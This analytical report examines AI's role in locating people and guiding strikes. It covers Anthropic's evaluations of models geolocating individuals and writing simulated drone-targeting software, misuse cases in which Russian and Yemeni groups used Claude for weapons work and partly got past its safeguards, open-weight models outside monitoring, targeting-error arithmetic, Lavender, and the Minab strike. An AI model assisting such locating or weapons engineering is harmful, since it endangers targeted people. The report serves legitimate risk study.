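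Anthropic suspects that its own precautions limited the models' performance, and that they would do better with unrestricted searching and more time to build a file on each person. The models regularly tried to identify people in order to locate them. In one case, a user mourning her grandmother had mentioned the surname, and both Mythos models searched family records. Their estimates were 87 to 95 km from the user's home.

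These results matter more to a private stalker than to a state. A security service that knows the schoolteacher's name can look up her address in a register, so it would use a rough location mainly to narrow down who might own an anonymous account. A stalker or gang can't search that register, so even a one-in-twelve chance of finding the right neighbourhood is new to them. A home address isn't enough for an armed attack, because the target may be out. Anthropic says its tests don't cover locating someone in near real time, for example on a thinly populated battlefield, and leaves that to future research.

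### Striking

Anthropic then tested, in simulation, whether models could write the software that steers a small drone to a target, which has usually taken highly trained engineers. The drone began a few hundred metres from a vehicle that somebody had already marked in its camera image, and the model's program had to fly it the rest of the way. Some Ukrainian drones work like this, with a pilot choosing the target and software flying the last stretch. The model had 12 launches per trial and could revise its program after each one. It got credit for every hit, so it did well only if it found a working solution early.

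Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of its launches. This fell to 47% when the car drove at road speed and to 8% when its colour blended into the background, which was still better than any other model. No model consistently hit cars that were camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys. Across all nine settings, Opus 5 hit the target on 20% of 540 launches. It beat the Mythos models, which are stronger at most other things, partly because it made small changes and tested them before using a launch.

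In a second test, the simulated drone dropped weights on a target. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 landed nearly every drop within five metres of a stationary, marked target. When the target weaved in gusty wind, Opus 5 got within five metres on 28% of flights, and the others almost never did. In a third test, the drone had to fly a route with unreliable satellite navigation. Every model except Sonnet 5 succeeded while the signal was good. When the signal dropped out near the destination, Opus 5 got within five metres about a third of the time. In the hardest version, a false signal led the drone astray, and no model succeeded.

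Anthropic calls these results a floor, because the models had no internet access and no human engineer to point out their mistakes. That is reasonable, but the simulated world was also simpler than the real one, and software that works in a simulator often fails on a real aircraft. More importantly for targeted coercion, the programs chased a car that a person had picked out, so none of them had to recognise anybody.

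Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes Drone-Bench, a test from the AI testing company Andon Labs. It measures whether a model can write software that lets a drone find a particular person inside an office, using a photograph of their face, and then follow them. The test has five parts, including mapping the rooms, detecting the person and keeping them in view. The baseline to beat was software that Andon's staff had written with the help of coding agents.

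The best of 15 models, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat that standard at least once on every part except the mapping, though on average it did so on only three of the five. On a real drone, it followed a person more closely than the staff's software did. It could not get from one room to another, and it once flew into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. The drone moved slowly, and Andon tested it only in a single office with a few people. Even so, Anthropic thinks a model that could map rooms properly would soon manage the whole job, since the other parts mostly work already.

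### Weapons projects that used Claude

People have already used Claude for this kind of engineering. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a small group in Russia, probably freelancers, set out to build a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The group tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards. It said it had money from Russia's defence ministry and other state bodies. Anthropic could not verify this and does not think the group was a state organisation.

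In the other case, a cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers in three weapons programmes, one of them for a guided rocket. The cell test-fired the rocket, apparently without success, and within hours was using Claude to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. Anthropic's safeguards stopped many of the cell's requests, but not all. Anthropic banned both groups' accounts, but by then the Yemeni cell had built simulation tools that don't depend on Claude.

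Both groups already had expertise and hardware, so it is hard to say how much Claude added. Anthropic states that its evaluations don't directly measure uplift, which is how much more somebody can do with an AI system than without it. Measuring uplift would require comparing people who have the model with similar people who don't. In the Yemen case, a weapons team found Claude useful enough to return to, which is some evidence of uplift, but the rocket still seems to have failed.

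Materials also remain a constraint, as Anthropic accepts. A model can't manufacture an airframe or obtain explosives, so a group without a workshop gains little from better guidance software. This limits armed attacks much more than other kinds of coercion. A security service already has officers and detention cells, and an extortionist needs only a way to send a message. For both, the hard part was finding out who the person was and what might frighten them, which a model can do without any equipment.

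### Models that anyone can download

If only a few companies had models with these abilities, those companies could watch for misuse and cut off the people responsible. Anthropic, for example, has added classifiers that detect and block requests for weapons work. Nobody can monitor or block requests to an open-weight model running on someone else's computer. A surveillance platform that a consultant built in Mali with Claude's help kept running after Anthropic banned the consultant's account, because the finished system used a model installed on site.

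Anthropic's results for Kimi K3 against its own models look like this:

| | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, median error | 37 km | 47 km | 181 km | 384 km | 385 km |
| Photographs placed within 1 km | 23.7% | 23.1% | 18.0% | 9.9% | 16.7% |
| Home from a week of posts, median error | 20 km | 21 km | 22 km | 31 km | 26 km |
| Simulated strikes, parked bright car | 70% | 53% | 80% | 5% | 15% |
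| Simulated strikes, all nine settings | 13% | 10% | 20% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

Kimi K3 is far behind in writing weapons software but much closer in finding people. Its median error in locating photographs was ten times that of Mythos Preview, though it placed 16.7% of them within 1 km of the correct location, nearly as many as Opus 5. All the models performed similarly with posts, and GLM 5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, did as well as Sonnet 5.

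Wen and Li found that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash were among their five best set-ups, level with models from OpenAI and Google, but Wen and Li didn't test any of Anthropic's models. Small models are catching up as well. The Decoder's *GeoVista brings open source AI geolocation to near parity* reports that GeoVista, an open model with only 7 billion parameters, named the right city for 72.7% of pictures in a test made by its own developers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 67.1%.

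The abilities that matter most for arrests, threats and blackmail are the ones that have spread furthest. Anthropic concludes from its results that democracies should protect their lead in chips and chipmaking equipment to slow down authoritarian governments. It has a commercial interest in this policy, and it is also in a dispute with Moonshot. According to The Next Web, it accuses Moonshot of secretly passing customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. The Soufan Center (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic's own model, Claude, was used to help identify targets before the American and Israeli strikes on Iran.

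The argument for chip controls may still be right. Fewer chips would slow the training of later Chinese models and would limit how many people a government could examine at once, because running a model over millions of files takes a lot of computing power. The controls would do much less to stop a small group from identifying forty people, since Kimi K3 is already available and forty cases need very little computing power.

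## When the targeting is wrong

Most tests of how well AI can find people start with someone the researchers know is there to be found, such as a forum user who also has a LinkedIn page. A security service that wants to know who is organising against it has to search the whole population, and nearly all of those people are not involved. Because there are so few organisers to find, a system can classify almost everyone correctly and still be wrong about almost everyone it flags.

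### Why a 99% accurate system can be 99% wrong

Suppose a country has 10 million people, of whom 1,000 organise protests. A system flags 99% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It finds 990 organisers but also flags 99,990 other people, so only about 1% of the people it flags are organisers.

The trouble comes from the base rate, which is the share of the population that really belongs to the group the service is looking for. Here it is 1 in 10,000. If b is the base rate, s the share of real organisers that the system flags and f the share of innocent people it flags, then

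share of flags that are correct = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

Catching the last ten organisers would barely change this fraction, but reducing f or searching a smaller group would change it a great deal. The last row of the table covers only the 20,000 people who joined a march, on the assumption that 200 of them helped organise it.

| People searched | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct |
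|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1% | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| 10 million | 0.01% | 990 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 20,000 marchers | 1% | 198 | 198 | 50% |

The table makes the system look better than it is, because it assumes that a service can cut false alarms without missing any organisers. Usually the same software has a threshold that somebody can raise or lower, and a stricter setting misses more organisers. If the stricter setting caught only 60% of them, the service would have 600 correct names and 1,000 wrong ones, and the 400 organisers it missed could still book the buses.

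Real false-alarm rates vary enormously with the task. Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles against 89,000 forum accounts, and their results imply less than one wrong match per million pairs compared. Whether two accounts belong to the same person has a definite answer, but whether somebody is a threat to the government is a much vaguer question, and the answer may depend on what she does next month.

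### A face among 49 million

A search for one face has an even lower base rate, since at most one person in the database can be the right one. In 2019 the Michigan State Police compared a still of a man stealing watches, taken from a Detroit shop's security video, with about 49 million photographs. If the software mistook only one stranger in a million for the thief, the search would still produce about 49 false matches.

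Face recognition software proposed Robert Williams as a match for a suspect on video, based on an old driving licence photograph. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked Williams out of a set of six pictures. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested him in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. Kashmir Hill reported the case in the New York Times (*Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*, 2020). Detroit's police chief blamed sloppy detective work, with some justification, because the state's report had warned that the match was only a lead and not grounds for arrest. In 2024 the city paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that officers would no longer arrest people on a face match alone.

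The detectives' second check, a photo line-up, failed because it was not independent of the first. The software had already searched millions of faces for one that resembled the thief, so a witness who compared that face with the video was likely to agree. Two independent checks that each wrongly flag 1% of innocent people will both flag only 0.01% of them, which is the difference between the first and third rows of the table.

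More accurate targeting wouldn't have helped everyone. In 2019, cameras in Moscow's metro correctly identified Nikolay Glukhin, who had staged a one-man demonstration. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how he took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2023 that facial recognition on this scale without strict safeguards violates privacy.

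### Lavender

Targeting errors matter most when the people identified are then bombed. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, describes a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and worked with AI targeting. They said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks, and that the army did not require officers to examine why. One source described the staff as a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was male. At that speed, one person could check the whole list in about five working weeks.

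According to Abraham, the officers knew that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time, based on a manual check of several hundred names. If that rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 of the people marked did not belong to either group. In a territory of roughly 2.2 million people, that is a false-alarm rate of less than 0.2%. Lavender could be right far more often than the imaginary system above partly because a much larger share of Gaza's population belonged to the targeted groups. The 10% figure also depends on who counts as a member. One officer said that when the army widened the definition, the system began to propose police and civil defence workers.

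The officers' check would have caught a woman marked by mistake, but not a man. Other software made such mistakes deadlier. The Conversation describes a system called "Where's Daddy?" that alerted the military when people on the list returned home, often to their families.

The Israeli military rejects this account. +972 shared its material with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), and the military told the Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that international law permits the strike.

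This is partly a dispute about words, since a database that ranks people by how likely they are to be militants could fit both descriptions. The larger dispute is about what officers do in practice. Tired officers could skip an independent examination even if the rules require it, and the agreement of six insiders deserves some weight. But the insiders are anonymous, and nobody outside the army can check the 10% figure.

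### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian officials count at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers (Yeung 2026, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*). A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157, and Iranian state media gave a higher toll.

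The United States was using the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, and suggests which unit should strike a target and with which weapon. It helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

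Most accounts agree that the mistake began with American records, which still listed the school as a military site. It stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. Satellite images had shown a playground, sports markings and separate entrances years before the attack. Some analysts noticed, but the main targeting database was not updated.

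People disagree about how much Maven contributed to this. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that Maven recommended the site as a target and that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted its recommendations too much. The sources also say that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg links to staff cuts. The same article reports that the retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues instead that people failed to update the data and that the reviewers had little reason to doubt it. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

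These accounts conflict less than their headlines make it seem. Nobody argues that Maven invented the military site or fired the missiles. It remains unclear whether staff would have looked harder if the software hadn't cut the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Comparing old and new satellite photographs would probably have revealed the new walls, but Semafor found it unclear whether anyone had asked for that comparison. It would have been an independent check, unlike Detroit's line-up, whereas spending another hour on the same out-of-date record would not have helped.

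The Pentagon had published no findings on the strike by 26 November, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. A preliminary inquiry in March concluded that the United States was responsible and had used outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*. Central Command received the inquiry's findings in April, KEYT reports, and an official attributed the later delay to the need to investigate failures going back years. In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime because it was indiscriminate. A State Department official told Yeung that the Trump administration did not find the report credible.

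Minab is not a case of targeted coercion, because the Americans thought they were attacking a naval base. But it shows how an error can pass down a targeting chain. It also shows why the number of wrong targets is a poor measure of harm, since one bad database entry led to more than 150 deaths.

### Do mistakes limit repression?

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that errors like those in the table limit what AI can do for a dictator, a problem they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A government that sets the threshold low punishes many innocent people, who resent it and learn that obedience doesn't keep them safe, while one that sets it high misses real opponents and mistakes their absence from the data for stability. In their view, governments therefore alternate between the two, tightening control around sensitive moments and loosening it when people object.

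The main example is China's health code, which gave each person a green, yellow or red status during the pandemic. A red code could confine a person to their home. Some people got red codes for no reason they could discover. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned codes red to stop bank depositors from travelling to a protest. That autumn, people in several cities demonstrated against the lockdowns, and in December the government dropped most of the restrictions.

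The sequence fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. People had spent nearly three years under lockdowns, which would have made them angry even if every code had been correct, and the red codes in Henan were deliberate abuse. Police also detained some protesters afterwards, so the government gave way on the pandemic rules but kept trying to find its critics. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works much better for confirming a known suspect's identity than for finding unknown suspects among millions of people.

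They go too far when they write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events". The formula stays the same, but a service can lower f by checking each flagged name a second time. They expect alerts to pile up faster than analysts can read them. At an hour for each of the 100,980 names, though, 50 officers would finish in about a year, which a country of 10 million can afford. A language model might do a first pass of this checking for much less. At the $1 to $4 per profile that Lermen and colleagues paid for their agent, the whole list would cost between $100,000 and $400,000. The second check also has to use different evidence from the first, which is harder to arrange.

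Their stronger points are about the data. People who know that a system reads their posts switch to code words or leave their phones at home, so last year's patterns no longer identify them. Local officials inflate or hide alerts depending on what their superiors want to see. Better software doesn't solve either problem, although a government could avoid the second by getting data directly from phone companies.

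Accuracy may also matter less than this argument assumes. A government that wants to silence people, not just remove particular organisers, may do well enough with a system that is usually wrong. If 1% of the population is flagged, the flags fall evenly, and each person knows 150 others, about 78% of people will know at least one person on the list. With the far more accurate system in the third row of the table, only about 3% will. The less accurate system therefore spreads far more fear and resentment.

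Which of the two is stronger depends on whether keeping quiet makes people safer. Suppose the system flags 5% of the million people who discuss politics online and 0.5% of the nine million who don't. It is still wrong about nearly everyone it flags, but anyone who stops talking about politics cuts her risk of being flagged by 90%. If she can't tell which words or friendships count against her, she has reason to avoid any that might, so the chilling effect reaches people no officer has looked at. If the system flagged people at random, silence would protect nobody, as with the random shootings Kalyvas describes.

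Anastasopoulos and Lian anticipate this reply and call such fear the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is watching. They accept that the bluff works for a time but think it is fragile, because frightened people hide their discontent from the government too, and because a single visible failure, such as a mask fooling a camera, can turn fear into anger. That is plausible, but people who know that a system makes mistakes can fear it more because of them, if a mistake can get them jailed.

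Iran, another of their examples, is less reassuring. Its cameras did not stop women from defying the dress code or keep people off the streets in January 2026. The government survived by firing on the crowds, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The failure of AI surveillance may limit selective repression without limiting repression overall, if the government has soldiers who are willing to shoot.

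### When there are more targets than time

Progressive Hub quotes a 2021 book in which an Israeli intelligence commander complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding targets and approving them. AI has removed much of the bottleneck in finding them. Israel also uses Habsora, which proposes buildings to bomb "almost automatically", according to reporting cited by The Conversation. If a system proposes more targets than staff can review, a commander can let the queue grow, find more reviewers or allow less time for each target. A police bureaucracy may accept a queue, but time is scarce in war, and an army that believes the enemy is about to move is much more likely to cut the time spent on each review.

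Suppose 50 reviewers each work eight hours a day. If they receive 100 proposed targets a day, they can spend four hours on each, but if they receive 1,000, they can spend only 24 minutes. Suppose also that 5% of proposals are wrong, and that a four-hour review catches 80% of the mistakes while a 24-minute review catches 30%. One wrong target a day then gets through at the slower pace and 35 at the faster one, so a tenfold increase in pace produces 35 times as many mistakes. These numbers are invented, but mistakes will grow faster than the number of strikes whenever hurried reviewers catch a smaller share of them.

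A list's accuracy also shapes the habits of the officers who review it. If 99 names in 100 are wrong, they will learn to dismiss alerts, and may dismiss the real organiser with the rest. If nine in ten are right, as the officers in Gaza believed, they will get used to approving them. Target lists probably also get worse as they get longer. American forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran in the first month, O'Connor reports, and by July their commander was telling Washington that the list was mostly exhausted. Once the obvious targets are gone, fewer of the remaining candidates are real targets, so even if the software's false-alarm rate stays the same, a larger share of those it flags will be wrong.

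Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that operators have so little time to review each target that mistakes are certain. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, puts more weight on checking the results of strikes, because an army that doesn't do so can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

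AI could also do some of the checking. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare every proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. Such a check might well have saved the school in Minab, since Semafor found a fair amount of public information showing it was there. Lewis says armies rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so they don't get them.

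## Drones and the readiness to use force

The break-even condition implies that leaders will order strikes more often when they have less to lose by it. Researchers have tested this mostly with armed drones, which keep the attacker's own people out of danger and can watch a target for hours before firing. AI plays little part in most of these drones, though Russia's V2U is an exception because it picks its own targets. According to Vision of Humanity's *Global Peace Index 2026 Report* (2026), Ukrainian intelligence estimated in mid-2025 that Russia flew the V2U 30 to 50 times a day. Ukraine's procurement agency, meanwhile, supplied 2.4 million drones steered by human pilots in one year, or about 6,600 a day. Drones therefore show what happens when force becomes easier to use for any reason, and this evidence applies to AI only as far as AI makes force easier to use in the same ways.

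### What people choose in experiments

Americans tend to support drone strikes. In 13 polls from 2012 and 2013, between 53% and 83% of respondents supported them against suspected terrorists abroad. In a 2014 poll on fighting the Islamic State, 56% favoured drone strikes and 43% favoured strikes by crewed aircraft. But polls like these can't show why. Respondents might think drones are more accurate, want to spare pilots, or have a frightening enemy in mind.

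Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, ran experiments to isolate the effect of the weapon on public support for an attack. In their basic design, each respondent read one of three invented news stories about a planned American attack, identical except that the attack used drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. They assigned the stories at random, so a consistent difference in support between the groups must come from the weapon. For two of the experiments, the polling company YouGov recruited respondents matched to the American adult population. The rest used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who tend to be younger and more liberal than other Americans. Walsh and Schulzke ran one experiment on both kinds of sample within a few weeks and got similar results.

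Respondents supported drone attacks more than the alternatives, but Walsh and Schulzke call the effect moderate. In one experiment that varied many features of an attack at once, the choice of weapon affected support about as much as the respondent's gender or the mission's chance of success. Republicans supported force more than Democrats did, but both preferred drones to ground troops.

An effect of this size could tip an evenly divided public, but it wouldn't make a hated war popular. It may also matter less in practice than in a survey, because many American drone strikes were covert, and a government doesn't need public approval for an attack that voters never hear about. How officials and officers would act is more relevant.

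Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who also commands a US Air Force reserve squadron, begins *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019) with two incidents. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia denied losing any aircraft. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and a pilot died. Russia responded by bombarding Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, sending warships to the Mediterranean and imposing sanctions. The United States behaved similarly during the Cold War. It generally refused to acknowledge the drones it lost over communist countries, but it mobilised forces on a large scale when North Korea shot down a crewed Navy reconnaissance plane in 1969.

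Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make leaders readier to start a military operation, because no pilot can die and no family will grieve publicly, but that they also make the operation less likely to escalate. *The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) gives three reasons for the lower risk of escalation. Drones collect intelligence that can prevent a dangerous misjudgement. A drone attack offends the other side's honour less than an attack by a crewed aircraft. And a state that loses a drone has less reason to retaliate, because it has lost only a machine.

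Lin-Greenberg (2018) tested the last of these with wargames in *Wargame of Drones*. National security professionals decided how to respond after an adversary shot down an American aircraft. Teams were randomly told either that the aircraft was a drone or that it had a crew, and the scenarios were otherwise the same. The results supported his prediction that people who lose a drone respond with more restraint. Watching teams argue also gives a much better sense than a survey can of why they hold back. But only 28 mid-career professionals took part, and since they played in teams, there were even fewer independent decisions.

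Seven survey experiments, one with 1,609 Mechanical Turk respondents, support the wargame results. Officers were five times more likely to shoot down an uncrewed Shahed 129 than a crewed Su-25 that posed the same threat. So drones make both their owners and their opponents more willing to shoot, because there is no pilot on board to be killed.

Amer Alnajar of Kennesaw State University summarizes Lin-Greenberg's thesis as "more but milder conflicts" in a review for the *Journal of Peace Research*. He admires much of the evidence but objects that Lin-Greenberg never weighs the two effects to say whether drones increase violence overall. The evidence covers individual incidents, while the policy advice, which includes reconsidering limits on drone exports, concerns whole conflicts. Lin-Greenberg concedes that drones shrink the range of deals that both sides would prefer to fighting, but Alnajar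 points out that Lin-Greenberg omits this from his caveats three pages later. The case studies also end in May 2022, before most of Russia's drone bombardment of Ukrainian cities.

Whether drones raise or lower total deaths depends on how often leaders use force and how often that force grows into war, and nobody has the real numbers. Suppose leaders face 100 crises. Without drones, they use force in ten, and two of those grow into wars. With drones, they use force in 30, but the chance that each use grows into a war falls from 20% to 5%, which makes 1.5 wars on average. If a small clash kills 10 people and a war kills 5,000, total deaths fall from about 10,100 to about 7,800. If the chance of escalation falls only to 10%, there are three wars on average and total deaths rise to about 15,300. The experiments suggest that drones change both the frequency of force and the risk of escalation,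 but they can't show which changes more in the real world.

In the version of the calculation where drones save lives, small clashes account for fewer than 300 of the 7,800 deaths, so tripling them hardly changes the total. Someone who cared only about avoiding wars would be right to ignore them, but they are central to targeted coercion. The claim that drones limit escalation is much less reassuring there, because restraint, in Lin-Greenberg's account, comes from governments deciding not to retaliate against one another. A person whom a drone follows down the street can't retaliate as a government can, so there was never much risk of escalation for the drone to reduce, and only the greater readiness to use force remains.

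In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg says that drones have widened the range of situations in which leaders are willing to use force, and he counts moral hazard among the problems drones raise. He calls his forecasts "probabilistic rather than deterministic". If a drone attack killed enough people, or the wrong person, the other side could retaliate as hard as it would for any other attack.

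### American strikes since 2001

The United States used armed drones sparingly at first. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, estimates that the country carried out 52 covert strikes under President George W. Bush, killing 416 people, about 167 of them civilians. Walsh and Schulzke put the total by the mid-2010s at about 421 strikes in Pakistan, 107 to 127 in Yemen and 15 to 19 in Somalia. Subtracting Bush's 52 leaves roughly 500 under President Barack Obama.

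American drone strikes in Pakistan rose sharply in 2008, when the rule for choosing targets changed, so the lower cost of drones doesn't alone explain the increase. The United States had armed Predator drones from 2001, yet it launched only two strikes in Pakistan in 2006 and four in 2007. It then launched about 36 in 2008, 54 in 2009 and 122 in 2010, before the number dropped to 73 in 2011 and 48 in 2012. Until 2008, operators needed to have located a particular militant leader. Under the new rule, they could also attack groups of armed men who behaved like militants, provided that no civilians seemed to be nearby. Officials call these "signature strikes". One American official was uneasy about how the dead were later classed as militants: "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are."

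The decline has a similar explanation. Civilian deaths were drawing increasing criticism in Pakistan, and the Obama administration tightened its procedures in early 2012. The drones were as cheap as before, but each strike now brought more blame and needed better evidence.

Cheap drones still mattered, because they gave leaders an option they would otherwise not have had. By 2008 the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were losing support and the hunt for Osama bin Laden was failing. Walsh and Schulzke think drones appealed to politicians then because they offered a way to do more without risking more American lives. Leaders may not use a cheaper form of force for years, until a political setback gives them a reason to. Comparing the years just before and just after a new technology arrived can therefore miss its effect.

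Later American strikes are harder to add to the series because public reports often describe attacks by both drones and crewed aircraft as "air strikes". This is true of the attacks that began in September 2025 on boats the US military says were carrying drugs. For example, US Southern Command announced a strike on 29 December 2025 that killed two people. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, records it as an airstrike and gives no type of aircraft, so it doesn't belong in a count of drone strikes unless better evidence turns up.

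The boat campaign may still show a lower threshold for using force, since the usual response to smugglers at sea is to stop the boat and arrest the crew. But drones would explain little of this, because people on a small boat can hardly threaten a crewed aircraft either, so using a drone reduces the attacker's risk very little. If the threshold has fallen, the likelier reason is that American leaders expect little blame.

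### Drones in many more hands

Most of what is known about drone attacks since then comes from Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), an independent organisation that records political violence from news reports, local monitors and other public sources. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) counts 469 non-state armed groups, including insurgents, militias, gangs and cartels, that used drones in an attack at least once in the past five years. In 2025, 58 of them did so for the first time, and non-state groups used drones in at least 17 countries.

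The figure of 469 is a running total of armed groups that have used drones, and some of them must have disbanded, because armed groups come and go quickly. Clionadh Raleigh, ACLED's chief executive, reports in her monthly column, *Raleigh Report*, that 906 non-state groups began operating in 2025 and 1,674 stopped (Raleigh 2025). Nearly all of the 469 were presumably violent before they had drones, so a group's first drone attack shows that it got a new weapon, but not necessarily that it became readier to use force.

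Colombia is a better place to look for a change in behaviour. ACLED recorded one drone attack there in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The attacks also spread from 12 municipalities in 2024 to 41 in 2025, far beyond the traditional conflict zones. Most hit police, soldiers and rival groups, though attacks that harmed civilians also rose sharply. A guerrilla attacking a police station with a rifle has to get near it and then get away, and a drone removes most of that danger. Some police stations were plausibly attacked only because of this, but the count doesn't show how many would otherwise have been attacked with a car bomb or a mortar.

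In Sudan, where the army has fought the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since 2023, drone attacks became more frequent and deadlier in 2025. The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026) cites ACLED figures showing that drones killed at least 2,670 people that year, including fighters. Attacks rose by 81% from the year before and deaths by 600%, so the average attack killed almost four times as many people. In January and February 2026, ACLED documented at least 198 drone strikes. At least 52 of them caused civilian casualties and killed 478 people, or about nine each (Sky News, *Sudan shows how the nature of war is changing* (2026)). The UN Human Rights Office found that drones killed more than 1,630 civilians from January to October 2026 (Bernacchi, *Drone Strikes Killed More Than 1,630 Civilians in Sudan* (2026)), nearly three-quarters of all the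 civilian deaths it documented (Arete News, *Nearly 75% of documented civilian deaths in Sudan are drone strikes* (2026)).

A drone strike aimed at one person can still kill several other people. In September 2025, a strike in Haiti aimed at a gang leader hit a child's birthday party. It killed eight children, and the gang leader escaped, according to a Washington Post investigation described by Business Report (2026). The attackers knew whom they wanted to hit but failed at the later steps of the targeting chain, where better information about who else was present would have helped most.

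In the Sahel, the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM has used drones in more than 100 violent incidents over three years, and ACLED has recorded 16 drone incidents involving Islamic State West Africa Province since 2014, six of them for reconnaissance (The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026)). Reuters' *African insurgents take to skies with Ukraine-inspired drone tactics* (2026) describes how African insurgents were copying tactics from the war in Ukraine by November 2026. In August the United Nations warned that cheap armed drones were making aid work more dangerous by giving more people access to lethal force (allAfrica's *Armed Drones Emerge As New Threat to Aid Workers* (2026)).

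Nobody has a reliable global count of drone attacks aimed at civilians. Faine Greenwood writes in *What Can We Do About Drone Attacks on Civilians?* (2026) that intentional attacks on civilians with small, cheap drones have become exponentially more common since early 2024. Greenwood's database, *Targeted Small Drone Attacks on Civilians*, maps examples from public sources, but Greenwood warns that it is incomplete and that the incidents have not been fully validated. The database can show that such attacks have occurred in a particular country, but any growth in the number of entries may partly reflect more thorough searching. ACLED counted more than 56,000 incidents of violence against civilians by all methods in 2025, the most in five years. It attributes 35% of them to state forces, up from 20% in 2020.

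### Bombardment and hunting in Ukraine

Most totals for drones in Ukraine combine two different kinds. Long-range drones fly hundreds of kilometres to hit cities, power stations and factories. Russia now regularly launches hundreds in one night, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine world's deadliest conflict in 2025*. These drones may terrorise a population, but their operators don't choose which individuals they kill. Short-range drones carry a camera that lets the pilot follow a single car or pedestrian. Civilian casualties from short-range drones more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, according to Global Rift's *The Vanishing Front Line* (2026).

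Conflict Intelligence Team, an independent Russian investigative group that counts casualties on both sides of the front, found that drones killed 1,376 people and injured 10,089 in 2025, more than all other weapons combined. It also found that the number injured had more than tripled since 2024. Russian border towns in the Belgorod region have also suffered regular attacks by small drones. On 1 January 2026, a Ukrainian drone strike reportedly killed 29 civilians at a café in Khorly, in the occupied part of Kherson region (ACLED, *Ukraine war situation update*, 2026).

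The violence had not eased by the summer. In the week of 11 to 17 July 2026, ACLED recorded 1,128 air and drone strikes, well over half of the conflict events it logged. It also recorded 239 incidents of violence aimed at civilians, which killed at least 136 people. In the three weeks around New Year, the average was about 93 such incidents and 45 deaths a week. The civilian figures cover all weapons, and that week was bad even for July, so they don't establish a trend in drone attacks alone.

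Russian forces are just across the Dnipro from Kherson, a city on the river's right bank. In May 2025 the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity in drone attacks on people in and around the city. It found that pilots who could see their victims on live video had attacked people on foot, in cars and at bus stops, and had also hit ambulances. In October 2025 the Commission found the same pattern along more than 300 km of the right bank, and concluded that Russian forces had also committed the crime of forcibly transferring the population. Russia denies targeting civilians.

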